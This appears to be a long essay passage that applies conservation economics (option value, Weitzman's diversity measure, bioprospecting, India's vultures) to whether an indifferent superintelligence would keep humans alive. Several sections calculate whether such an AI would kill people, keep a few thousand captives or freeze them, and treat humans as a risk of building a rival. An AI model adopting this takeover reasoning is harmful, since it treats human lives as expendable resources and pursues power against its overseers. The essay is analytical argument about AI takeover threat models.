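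The example assumes a 1 in 10 chance that the species is valuable. Donald Maier, an independent scholar, thinks the real chance for most species is so small that option value gives people no reason to save them. Maier (2012) points out in *Theories of Biodiversity Value* that people cultivate about 7,000 of roughly 320,000 kinds of plant, and keep about 40 species of livestock out of millions of animal species. The useful species are mostly on farms already and would probably survive a mass extinction. Saving a wild species can be expensive. Protecting right whales means slowing or rerouting ships, and protecting polar bears means reversing climate change. He argues that the mere possibility of a future benefit is worth almost nothing compared with such costs.

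The figures show that few species are useful now, but they don't show how many would prove useful if somebody studied them. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of a wild relative of corn that botanists had recently found in Mexican mountains slated for development. Unlike corn, it grows back every year. If breeders could cross the two, American farmers might save about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural, and more than forty years later farmers still replant their corn every spring. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving that much would have been worth $400,000 a year, which might pay for guarding a mountainside but not for rerouting a shipping lane. Maier's objection is therefore strongest against expensive conservation.

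In *Biodiversity's option value* (2018), Daniel Faith, a biologist whose work Maier criticises, replies that variety benefits people now, even before any discovery, by keeping their options open. If people keep many kinds of living things, useful ones will go on turning up, though nobody can say in advance which.

In *Response to "Biodiversity's option value"*, Maier (2018) answers that Faith has changed his position. For decades, Faith had described option value as the value of unanticipated future benefits, and Maier thinks Faith can't defend that view by redefining option value as a benefit people enjoy today. Maier adds that many people's worry about narrowing future choices doesn't help Faith's case, because slaveholders also worried about losing ways to grow their crops, and that was no reason to keep slavery.

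Faith is right that an option can be worth having today. Fire insurance, for example, is worth having even in a year without a fire. But nobody would buy it for a house that couldn't burn, so its value today still depends on what might happen later. Anyone who calls option value a current benefit therefore still has to say how likely the future benefits are and how large.

Faith's point about numbers is better. If each of a thousand species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useful, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is. Larger numbers make a discovery more likely but don't raise the average value of a species, so they wouldn't justify saving a thousand species one at a time if saving each one cost more than that species was worth. They do justify more conservation when the same spending protects many species, as in a rainforest, where protecting one tract of land protects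 thousands.

### Species that might do harm

An unknown species may also turn out to be a pest. *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history*, a 2019 review, notes that some writers on option value count such harms, while others assume only benefits. Maier cites an estimate that parasitic species outnumber free-living ones by four to one, so that saving species in general mostly saves parasites. He also argues that option value could easily be negative, because both the supply of biodiversity and the demand for it are uncertain, while the money people save by not conserving it is fairly certain.

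That may be true of the insurance premium, which can be positive or negative, but not of quasi-option value. Even if a species might do harm, people who keep it can still get rid of it once they know it is harmful. At worst, what they learn doesn't change what they do. The harm the species does in the meantime and the money people spend on keeping it still count against waiting.

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals and occasionally people. From the 1950s, governments drove it out of North and Central America by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. In the 2020s it broke through the barrier in Panama, and by late 2024 it was back in Mexico. In May 2025, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues discussed in *Science* whether to use genetic engineering to make such species extinct. They concluded that deliberate extinction might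 be acceptable, but only very rarely.

Option value gives some reason to hesitate, since the fly may have a use nobody has thought of. But people already know a good deal about the fly, so an undiscovered use seems unlikely, and every year of waiting means more animals eaten alive.

Option value is a reason to keep some screwworms somewhere, but they don't have to be wild. The campaign against the flies depends on a factory in Panama that breeds tens of millions of them every week. If the wild flies disappeared, a small breeding colony would preserve almost everything that anyone might later want from the species, without hurting any cattle.

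### The same argument addressed to an AI

In 2023 the economist James Miller, with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, published an open letter giving a future superintelligence self-interested reasons to spare humanity, including option value. They argue that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows when it first becomes able to kill everyone, and that it might discover a use for people. They admit that it might be able to bring people back, but ask whether it is sure that this would take fewer resources than leaving them alone. If it is determined to kill everyone, they ask it to make sure first that it can bring people back.

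This possibility changes the calculation. In the habitat example, suppose that people can rebuild the species later at a cost of *R*. They convert now and collect the 2. Nine times out of ten the species turns out to be worthless, and they never need it. One time in ten they pay *R* and get back something worth 60. Converting first is then worth

$$2 + 0.1 \times (60 - R) + 0.9 \times 8 = 15.2 - 0.1R$$

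and preserving is still worth 13.2. So preserving wins only if 0.1 × *R* is more than the 2 lost by waiting, which means that *R* has to be above 20. (If *R* is above 52, rebuilding is never worthwhile, because the farmland is worth 8 anyway. Converting is then worth 10 again, and preserving still wins.)

The letter compares the resources needed to preserve people with those needed to kill and then recreate them. But an AI that killed people would certainly save the resources needed to preserve them, and would spend resources on recreating them only if it turned out to need them. If it thought the chance of this was 1 in 1,000, it would have a reason to keep people only if recreating them took more than a thousand times as many resources as keeping them, and the possible benefit of having them was that large too. Alex Beyman, who wrote a reply to the letter, complains that it gives no figures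 for its comparison. Reliable figures would hardly have been possible, but the calculation shows that the chance of needing people matters as much as the resources needed to recreate them.

For an AI with detailed enough records of people, *R* might be low. Krutilla's argument about technology would then fail, because it holds only if nobody can manufacture what nature made. Fisher and Krutilla observe that even a good restoration may not satisfy everyone, just as collectors pay far less for a painting once they suspect it is a forgery. But an indifferent AI would mind the difference between the original people and copies only if its purpose required the originals or the copies lacked something it needed.

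The calculation favours killing people first because it assumes that the AI could discover whether it needed people after they were gone. If it could find out only by studying living people, it would have to recreate them every time, including the nine times out of ten when they proved useless. Preserving them would then be the better choice whenever *R* was above 2, not 20. The letter's argument is therefore much stronger for uses that the AI could not discover by thinking or reading. It is hard to say whether people have any such uses for a superintelligence, but an AI that already had good records and a good theory of human behaviour would probably expect few.

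### When the AI has little left to learn

Option value is a reason to postpone a decision only while there is more to find out. The commenter quoted earlier, who played an AI with a pointless goal, replied to this letter that such an AI would make working out its best strategy a top priority. After that, uncertainty would no longer give it a reason to keep humans.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly this could happen. Suppose that an AI starts with a 10 percent chance that people have some important use, and that each year of research has an even chance of finding it if it exists. After one year without a discovery, the chance falls to about 5 percent. After two, it is below 3 percent, which in the habitat example is already too low to justify waiting. If the AI did research faster, the chance would fall to that level sooner. The AI's capacity to learn is a reason for it to wait, as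 the letter argues, but it may also make the wait very short.

They could reply that no agent can be certain it has thought of everything, and that keeping people would take such a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources that even a minute chance of a large benefit would justify waiting. This reply works as long as the resources are worth less than that chance. But an AI that has searched hard for uses for people and found none might put the chance at one in a billion, and even a tiny share of its resources could be worth more than that.

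Waiting may also be dangerous for the AI. In Soares's scenario, the risk is that people will build a rival superintelligence. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where delaying a decision saves money that governments might waste but allows irreversible damage. In the habitat example, waiting is better by 3.2, so an expected loss of more than 3.2 from waiting would reverse the decision. The danger is probably greatest early on, when the AI is weakest, which is also when it has the most to learn. Later it might be powerful enough to wait safely, but it might also have too little left to learn to have a reason to wait.

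### Keeping a few thousand people

Beyman also replies that an AI could keep its options open without keeping everyone. He says that conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them, and that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would be enough for an AI that wanted to guard against surprises.

The habitat example supports him. Suppose that the species can survive on a tenth of the land and spread back over the rest if it proves valuable. People could convert the other nine tenths at once, gain 1.8 of the 2 from conversion, and still expect the full 13.2. The total of 15 is better than preserving the whole habitat would give. Fisher and Krutilla showed that the prospect of learning increases the best share of an area to preserve, but that share can still be small.

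Some uses might need more than a few thousand captives, who couldn't show an AI how a city of ten million works or produce things that only a large society can. An AI that suspected it might need either would have a reason to keep more people, or at least records good enough to start a large society again. But for most uses it could imagine, a few thousand people would preserve nearly the same option as eight billion, and with good enough records it might not need to keep anyone alive.

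## Species and people as sources of information

Records can replace a living population only if they capture what made it useful. For many wild species the useful part is a molecule, and the organism's DNA holds the instructions for making it. In *Valuing Biodiversity*, Simpson and Sedjo compare genetic resources to recipes. Plants and animals make chemicals to fight infection, catch prey or avoid being eaten. Millions of generations of trial and error have made some of these more ingenious than what a chemist would have designed. Chemists can extract these natural chemicals or use them as blueprints for synthetic ones.

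### A hot spring and a lizard

In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, from a hot spring in Yellowstone. It grows best at about 70°C, so its enzymes survive heat that would destroy most others. Two decades later, biochemists at Cetus, a Californian company, were developing the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. The heat destroyed the enzyme they were using, so they had to add more in every cycle. Taq polymerase, an enzyme from the hot spring bacterium, survived the heat, so a machine could run the whole reaction unattended. Forensic laboratories and Covid testing centres came to depend on the method.

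The second case is a diabetes drug. In the early 1990s John Eng, an endocrinologist in New York, found a hormone called exendin-4 in the venom of the Gila monster, a North American lizard. Exendin-4 resembles GLP-1, a human hormone that helps the pancreas release insulin after a meal, but it lasts for hours, while GLP-1 breaks down within minutes. A synthetic copy of exendin-4 went on sale in 2005, the first of the class of drugs that now includes Ozempic.

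Neither product is still a reason to protect the organism it came from. Manufacturers make Taq polymerase in gut bacteria that carry the copied gene, and they build the lizard's hormone from amino acids, so patients would still get their doses if the Gila monster went extinct. By the earlier test, the substitute became as good as the original once somebody had copied the relevant information. A species therefore stays valuable as a source of information only if it holds information that nobody has recorded yet.

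### Weitzman's measure of diversity

Much of the unread information in one species is also in its relatives. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to measure the diversity of a collection from the differences between each pair of its members. If *S* is the collection and *d* is the distance from species *i* to its nearest relative among the others, then

$$V(S) = \max_{i \in S}\left[\,V(S \setminus i) + d(i,\, S \setminus i)\,\right]$$

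where *S* \ *i* means the collection without *i*. In practice, one adds the species one at a time, counts for each only how far it is from the closest species already there, and picks the order that gives the largest total. A single species on its own counts as zero.

This example compares two gecko species whose ancestors separated 10 million years ago with the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile that looks like a lizard but whose ancestors separated from those of lizards and snakes about 250 million years ago. The totals below measure distance in millions of years.

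| Survivors | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Both geckos and the tuatara | 260 |
| One gecko and the tuatara | 250 |
| Both geckos | 10 |
| Any one species | 0 |

If one of the two gecko species goes extinct, the loss is 10, and if the tuatara goes extinct, the loss is 250. But once one gecko species is gone, the loss from the other's extinction is also 250, because it is the only lizard left.

Conservationists also have to consider what they can afford. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines Noah with too small an ark and derives a rule for ranking the species that want to board. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains its terms. The priority of a species is

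$$R = (D + U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C}$$

where *D* is its distinctiveness, *U* is any direct usefulness or appeal (goats are useful, pandas are cute), *ΔP* is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and *C* is what the project costs. The rule is a close approximation to the best choice, and the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

In the example, suppose *U* stays at zero and a million dollars would raise either the tuatara's chance of survival by 1 percentage point or one gecko's by 20 points. The tuatara scores 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. If the other gecko is safe, the first gecko scores 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the money should go to the tuatara even though it would improve the gecko's chances more. If the other gecko has only a 50% chance of surviving, the first gecko's expected distinctiveness is 130, halfway between 10 and 250. Its score is then 130 × 0.2 = 26, so the money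 should go to the gecko.

An AI that applied this measure to genes would not find humans very distinctive. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps 6 or 7 million years ago, so humans are closer to their nearest living relative than either gecko is to its own. But the measure works with any kind of distance, and an AI might care more about languages, inventions and institutions, where humans have no close relative. Much of that information is already in libraries and on servers, though.

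### What one more species is worth to a drug company

In the 1990s many conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to save rainforests. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated the most that a company should pay to keep one more species available. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, restate their formula for a single search as

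$$v = (pR - c)(1 - p)^N$$

Here *p* is the chance that a given species yields the product, *R* is the profit from it, *c* is the cost of a test, and *N* is the number of other species. The first bracket is the expected gain from testing the extra species. The second part is the chance that all the others fail, because only then would the company need the extra one.

Simpson (1997), in *Biodiversity Prospecting*, explains why the result is small whatever *p* is. If useful compounds are common, another species probably only contains one that researchers already have, as tea contains the same caffeine as coffee. If they are so rare that duplicates are unlikely, another species probably contains nothing useful.

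The 1996 calculation assumed 250,000 plant species, a profit of $450 million, a cost of $3,600 per test and a *p* of 12 in a million, which was chosen to make the answer as large as possible. The expected gain from a test, after subtracting its cost, is $1,800, and the chance of needing the test is about 5 percent, so the species is worth about $90 per search. With ten or eleven searches a year for ever and a discount rate of 10 percent, its total value is about $9,400. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the species would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar per search, because researchers would almost certainly find the product in another species. If *p* were below 8 in a million, a test wouldn't pay for itself.

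Even at $9,000 per species, the value per hectare of forest is small, because each hectare contributes only a tiny fraction of a species to the total that survives. In western Ecuador, the richest region in the study, it came to $21. Simpson's article the following year, which also drew on a second model, put it at $2.29. Either amount gives a farmer who wants to clear the land little reason not to.

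In *Valuing Research Leads*, Rausser and Small (2000) objected that nobody searches at random. Oil companies pay a great deal to drill where geologists expect oil, even though other land is plentiful. Biologists also have clues. Frogs, which have no shell, often defend themselves with poisons, and plants in places full of insects may have evolved pesticides. Researchers found one promising anticoagulant after screening the venom of only 70 kinds of snake. Because a good clue saves many failed tests, a promising site is worth paying for even when ordinary ones are nearly worthless. In their simulation, a hectare was worth $9,177 in western Ecuador, $5,473 in New Caledonia and nothing in the Californian hotspot.

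The stated difference between the two studies is therefore whether researchers know in advance which leads are promising. Costello and Ward checked how much this matters by running the second model with the sites in random order. The value in Ecuador fell from $9,177 to $8,836. Searching the worst sites first lowered it only to $8,455. Most of the gap between the studies' estimates came from other assumptions that neither study had defended.

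| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant species available | 250,000 | 39,605 | 12.5 times higher |
| Exponent relating species to area | 0.25 | 1 | 4 times higher |
| Searches per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | 2.5 times higher |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | 2.5 times higher |

The exponent describes how the number of species grows with land area. At 0.25, an extra hectare of a large forest adds few species, because most of those living there also live elsewhere in the forest. At 1, each extra hectare adds the same number. The estimate depends most on whether plants outside the 18 richest regions count as substitutes. They should, since a drug can come from a plant in an ordinary meadow. After reviewing the evidence for each number, Costello and Ward estimated an average of $1.23 a hectare for the richest region, or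 $14 if some leads are much better than others.

They also calculated that if a mass extinction eliminated three quarters of known plant species and all the undiscovered ones, the average for the richest land would rise to about $700 a hectare. Drug companies might then pay enough to stop a farmer clearing the land in some places, but only after most plant species had been lost.

The companies behaved much as the lower estimates implied. Merck paid a Costa Rican institute, INBio, $1 million in 1991 for access to its samples. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, Simpson recalls that Merck gave away its Costa Rican collection twenty years later, and that by 2013 INBio was asking the public for donations to pay its staff. (Another company did develop an enzyme for processing cotton from Costa Rican samples.)

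Duplicates can have some value as insurance, like the second species that the farmer in the earlier model kept in reserve. Kassar and Lasserre's *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value* adds that a reserve is worth more if its value tends to rise when the value of the species in use falls. Banana growers benefited from a reserve in the twentieth century, when a fungus ruined the variety they relied on and they switched to another that resisted it.

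In Rausser and Small's model, cheaper testing lowers the value of the best leads when leads are plentiful. Knowing which leads are most promising is valuable because it saves tests, and this saves little money when each test costs almost nothing. A superintelligence that could predict a molecule's effects by computation would have very cheap tests.

### The market for genetic sequences

Researchers can now often download a plant's genetic sequence from a public database instead of obtaining a physical sample. Since the 1990s, countries have been able to charge for physical samples of the plants that grow there under the Convention on Biological Diversity, but a company that uses only the sequence may never ask for a sample and so avoid the charge.

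At a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, the convention's members agreed to set up a fund to collect money from companies that profit from such data. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Larger companies in industries such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding are supposed to pay it 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The agreement also covers AI companies that use the data. At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary, however, and the first reported contribution was $1,000, from a small firm called TierraViva AI.

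AI has increased the demand for genetic sequences. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 genomes. It can extend a partial genome much as a language model continues a sentence. Later that year, researchers at the institute and at Stanford used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Basecamp Research, a London company, trains models on sequences it collects around the world and pays royalties to the places they come from.

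A model like this needs genomes from a wide variety of species, and biologists have so far produced good ones for only a few thousand of the nearly two million named species of animals, plants and fungi. AI developers therefore have a reason to want the others to survive until somebody has sampled them. But one sample is usually enough to sequence a species' genome, and losing the habitat afterwards doesn't affect the model. The Cali Fund could protect habitats for longer because its payments continue while a company profits from the data. Companies can get the data without paying, so the fund works only as far as governments or public opinion can make them contribute.

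### Smallpox in the freezer

People may keep very little of an organism when they want it only for information, as with the smallpox virus. The virus killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. People deliberately eradicated it in the wild through vaccination, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, still keep all the known stocks in freezers. Researchers have used these samples to develop tests, vaccines and antiviral drugs in case the disease returns.

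The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) make decisions, set June 1999 as the date for destroying the stocks, then postponed it. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy them once essential research is complete, but it hasn't set a new date. According to PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a health campaign group, members of the WHO's Executive Board asked for regular inspections of both laboratories at a meeting before the 2024 Assembly. They also welcomed information about an outbreak of the related disease mpox, against which many countries had used countermeasures developed for smallpox.

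Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox stocks worry about an accident. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Supporters of keeping the stocks think more research could save lives if somebody released smallpox from a hidden supply. Neither side proposes letting the virus circulate again, even though scientists would learn things from an epidemic that they can't learn from frozen samples.

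Smallpox is an extreme case, because few organisms have been so dangerous to people. The comparison fits an AI that sees humans both as a source of information and as the species most likely to build it a rival. Freezing a population removes nearly all the danger and preserves a good deal of the information, though the amount depends on what the AI wants to know. A thawed virus does everything that a wild one did. Human embryos have grown into healthy babies after thirty years in a freezer, but embryos have no language or memories, so an AI that wanted to study those would need living adults or very good records of them.

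### The argument that an AI would keep people as data

Tom Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* argues that no record of humanity could be good enough to replace living people. Dekan assumes an AI that wants to learn as much as possible. He says that any model of humanity, like a map, leaves something out. He appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given thing. The shortest program for a human life, unlike that for a repetitive pattern, may be nearly as long as a full account of the life. If so, an AI that destroyed people would lose something it could neither compress nor predict, so it would keep them and continue to observe them.

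A commenter objected that, by the same argument, an AI could keep learning for ever by computing more digits of pi, and could use the atoms in people's bodies to do it. Dekan answered that an AI would prefer more complex subjects. By his own measure of complexity he is right about pi, because a short program can print its digits. But random noise scores higher on this measure than anything else. Describing the water in a bath molecule by molecule would take more data than describing the person sitting in it, yet people don't preserve bathwater. Information matters to an AI only if it helps with something the AI wants, and complexity doesn't guarantee that.

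Dekan also appeals to chaos, citing a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about billiard balls. To predict the ninth collision, one has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and to predict the fifty-sixth, one would need to know about every particle in the universe. Human society is probably at least as unpredictable. But someone who watches the fifty-sixth collision learns how that shot ended and almost nothing about the next one. An observer of an unpredictable system will always see new events but may learn little from them. And the most obvious reason to predict people is to deal with them, which an AI would no longer need to do if they were gone.

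The AI's models of people would almost certainly be imperfect, but whether this matters depends on their purpose. Engineers build safe bridges with models that ignore individual atoms. Dekan accepts that a rough model is enough for routine tasks but says it would miss rare events, such as an unexpected invention. A commenter replied that an AI would need real people only to calibrate its simulations, then added that it might want to keep some to check the simulations against. This is reasonable, since a model can gradually stop matching its subject without anyone noticing, but it justifies keeping only as many people as the checking requires.

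If an AI could make and run a detailed scan of a brain, the scan would be a better substitute than an ordinary model because it could react to new situations. Dekan objects that such a simulation would be conscious, so switching it off would be killing. This concern could stop an AI with moral scruples, but not one that is as indifferent to the simulation as it was to the original.

### Whether the AI's goals need this knowledge

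Dekan assumes that the AI values learning for its own sake, which is a large assumption. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to avoid it by arguing that almost any goal makes greater intelligence useful, that intelligence is the ability to find patterns, and that an AI can't find new patterns in its own simulations because these only work out the consequences of what it already knows. On this view, the AI needs complexity from outside itself, and human civilisation is the richest known source. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips might one day meet a rival that wanted screwdrivers, and some pattern in human history might help it win.

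The argument about simulations is overstated. A chess program that plays against itself discovers strategies that no human had found, using only the rules of chess. But a simulation can't supply facts that nobody put into it, and the screwdriver example depends on such facts. If an AI expects to meet minds that evolved on other planets, humans are its only example of an evolved species that built a technological civilisation, which makes them extremely distinctive in Weitzman's terms.

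This is probably the best argument for keeping people as a source of data, because it would apply even if the AI no longer had to deal with humans. But the AI could instead study its own history and that of other AIs, or breed new intelligent animals and observe them. Breeding experiments would let it test hypotheses about how intelligence evolves, whereas human history is a single case with no control group. Some supporters think humans would remain informative for billions of years, while some critics think a single generation would supply more than enough data. Nobody can settle this without knowing what the AI wants to learn, but the AI need only consider how much another year of observation would add, and that amount almost certainly declines over time.

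### How many people, and in what condition

The drug-research formula roughly shows how fast the value of extra people declines. Suppose each person is a lead that might contain the answer to some question, and testing is free. Whatever the chance *p* that a given person has the answer, the last person is worth at most about 1/(2.7*N*) of the answer's value, where *N* is the number of other people. That is one part in 22 billion with eight billion people and one part in 27,000 with ten thousand, so cutting the population to ten thousand would make each remaining person nearly a million times more valuable. An AI with many questions would value people more, but even with a million questions, the last of eight billion people would be worth less than a twenty-thousandth of one answer.

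Small samples work well for ordinary statistics. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about one percentage point. Finding rare traits takes more people. A trait found in one person in a million has only a 1 percent chance of turning up in a sample of 10,000, but about 8,000 people alive today would have it. This supports Dekan's point about rare events. However, an AI could survey everyone first and then keep one person with each rare trait.

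For questions about whole civilisations, however, eight billion people in one connected world are in some ways a single observation. An AI that wanted a larger sample might want thousands of civilisations. One of Dekan's commenters imagines thousands of planets where real people live ordinary lives under an artificial sky. More humans might then exist than would ever have existed otherwise, but the AI would choose their circumstances and could give many of them wars and famines for comparison.

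*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that an AI would leave Earth alone because interference would contaminate the data, and that it would expand quietly into space and perhaps never reveal itself. This reason for keeping people is unusually attractive because few self-interested reasons would leave them free. A commenter doubted that a happy, undisturbed society was the best source of surprises, and suggested that an AI might get more from people forced to be creative or from a species designed for the purpose. Human research suggests that an AI could either leave its subjects alone or control them. Primatologists watch wild chimpanzees from a distance to avoid changing their behaviour, but medical researchers keep millions of mice in cages because controlled experiments answer their questions faster.

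The essay offers the sterilisation of Mars probes as evidence that humans increasingly protect undisturbed complexity. The example is a good one, because space agencies sterilise probes largely so that they can trust any signs of life they find on Mars. But Mars currently has no other use. A better comparison would be a place that people wanted both to study and to build on. In those places, people usually let archaeologists dig for a few months and then build.

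### What current AI systems need from people

Today's AI systems learn from human data, and for a while some research suggested that they would always need more. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, having it generate text, training the next model on that text, and repeating the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer material and added its own mistakes, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round prevented most of the damage.

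Later work showed that the result depended heavily on throwing the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two procedures, one that replaces the data in each round and one that adds to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the original data are kept and each round adds to them, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its starting level. They found the same pattern in language models and image generators.

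Synthetic text can also help train language models. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third machine-rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage. The rephrased text was also based on text that people wrote.

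Other developers have reduced the human contribution further. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1-Zero in January 2025 that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. It tried mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. In May 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, a system that also invents its own programming problems and checks the answers by running the code. In November, the French company Pleias released small language models trained entirely on synthetic text, which it had generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

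All of these systems rely on human data. R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both started from models already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and their methods work best where a machine can check the answer. No program can check in the same way whether a joke is funny. On present evidence, developers need less new human data than the first reports of model collapse suggested, but they still need a good deal of existing human data.

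Text that people had already written protected the models from collapse, and an AI could get that text from an archive without keeping people alive. Today's systems also learn from human text partly because their job is to talk to people and do what people want, which an indifferent AI might have no interest in doing. Intelligence in general doesn't require as much data as these systems use. A child learns to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while developers train large models on tens of trillions. A superintelligence could presumably learn at least as efficiently as a child.

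Model collapse shows that a system can't learn about the world from its own output alone. A chatbot learns about the world mostly from human writing. An AI with its own laboratories and telescopes would have other sources, and would need living people only to answer questions about people.

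## Ecosystem services and AI's dependence on human work

Many species are useful for work that they can do only while alive. A DNA sample can preserve the genetic instructions for making a lizard's hormone, but pollination requires living bees. People are useful to AI systems in the same way. Electricians, for example, repair the power lines that supply AI systems with electricity, and stored information about electricians couldn't do that work. A superintelligence that needed electricians would have to keep some alive, at least until it had machines to replace them.

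Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from working ecosystems, such as pollination, clean water and disposal of carcasses. *The Costs of Inaction with Respect to Biodiversity Loss* (Heal, 2005) also lists a stable climate, fertile soil and flood control. Most people would die without these services. But people usually choose whether to drain one marsh or lose one kind of beetle, and hardly ever between all of nature and none of it, so their dependence on ecosystems does not show that destroying a particular species would be foolish.

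### The value of everything and the value of one more

In 1997 Robert Costanza and colleagues estimated in *Nature* what the world's ecosystems were worth. They collected estimates of the value a hectare of each type of ecosystem provides in a year, covering 17 services, and multiplied each by that ecosystem's worldwide area. The total came to between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion. The world economy at the time produced about $18 trillion a year.

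Economists objected that this total didn't measure anything meaningful. If it was what people would pay to keep the services, it was impossible, because people can't pay more than they have. If it was the compensation they would need for losing all the services, it was what the economist Michael Toman called "a serious underestimate of infinity", because no sum of money would help people who had no food or water.

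The multiplication was also a mistake, because the value of one hectare depends on how many others there are, just as a person's first litre of water a day is worth more than the thousandth. In a simulation of Costa Rican coffee farms, the loss from clearing one more hectare of forest ranged from nothing to $700. The valuable hectares were those with no other forest nearby to supply bees.

The same distinction applies to species. Someone deciding whether to save a species needs to know what would change if only that species disappeared. Its loss may change nothing, even if people couldn't live without the ecosystem it belongs to, or it may cause a public health disaster.

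### India's vultures

A flock of vultures can strip a dead cow to its bones in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria in the meat. India has more than 500 million farm animals, and because of religious rules, people eat few of those that die naturally. Farmers relied on vultures to remove the carcasses. In the second half of the 1990s, the number of vultures, which may once have exceeded 50 million, fell by more than 95 percent. Nobody knew why until 2004, when researchers found that diclofenac, a common painkiller, makes vultures' kidneys fail. Farmers had been giving cheap versions to their cattle since about 1994, after its patent expired.

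Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, used the collapse as a natural experiment. They compared changes in death rates between Indian districts where the affected vultures had probably been common and districts where they had been rare. Their main sample was 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005. Death rates in the two groups moved together until farmers began using the drug, then diverged. Between 2000 and 2005, the loss of the vultures raised the death rate in their former districts by an estimated 4.7 percent. This amounts to about 104,000 extra deaths a year, or $69.4 billion in annual damage if each death is valued at $665,000.

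Dogs and rats eat carcasses too, but they leave flesh to rot and spread disease. Rabies vaccine sales rose sharply after 1996. In urban areas that had lost their vultures, faecal bacteria in the water more than doubled, though Frank and Sudarshan are more confident that levels rose than they are about the size of the increase.

Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues, in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*, dispute the estimate, although some of them work to conserve vultures. Official registers missed about half of all deaths in this period, so the recorded death rate could have risen just because registration improved. If so, recorded death rates should have become more alike as districts with poor records caught up with the others. Dalvi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found this pattern. They add that rabies declined in India as a whole.

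Better registration of deaths could explain the result only if it improved faster in vulture districts than elsewhere, beginning in about 1994. This is possible, because nomadic herders, whose deaths are increasingly recorded, often live where vultures used to. But Frank and Sudarshan got similar results when they compared districts only within the same state, and rabies might have declined even further if the vultures had survived. Losing the vultures probably killed many people, but the estimate of 104,000 deaths a year is much less certain than it looks.

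Even if the figure is right, vultures would be worth much less than $69.4 billion a year to someone who could organise a substitute. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that enough incinerators for all of India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year, roughly a ninetieth of the damage. India suffered the larger loss because it had very few incinerators and because farmers who dump a carcass in a river don't bear the cost of the disease it spreads. One modern machine in Delhi stood idle for years because nobody brought carcasses to it. In the state of Maharashtra, a village cleanliness campaign changed carcass disposal so much that conservationists had to set up "vulture restaurants" to feed the remaining birds.

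The $69.4 billion also consists entirely of the value of human lives, so an AI running India that was indifferent to those lives would not count it. The loss of the vultures would matter to the AI only if the carcasses interfered with something it wanted.

### Bats and insecticide

When American farmers lost bats to disease, they used more insecticide as a substitute, which may have killed infants. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, has killed large numbers of North American bats since 2006, and bats eat insects that damage crops. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, compared counties that the disease had reached with counties that it hadn't. According to Ynetnews' *The Bat Epidemic and Infant Mortality*, he used data from 1,185 counties, of which 245 were affected. Farmers in the affected counties increased their use of insecticide by 31.1 percent, and infant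 mortality there rose by 7.9 percent. ScienceAlert reports that this amounted to about 1,334 additional deaths. Frank argues that any other cause would have had to appear in the same places as the disease at about the same time.

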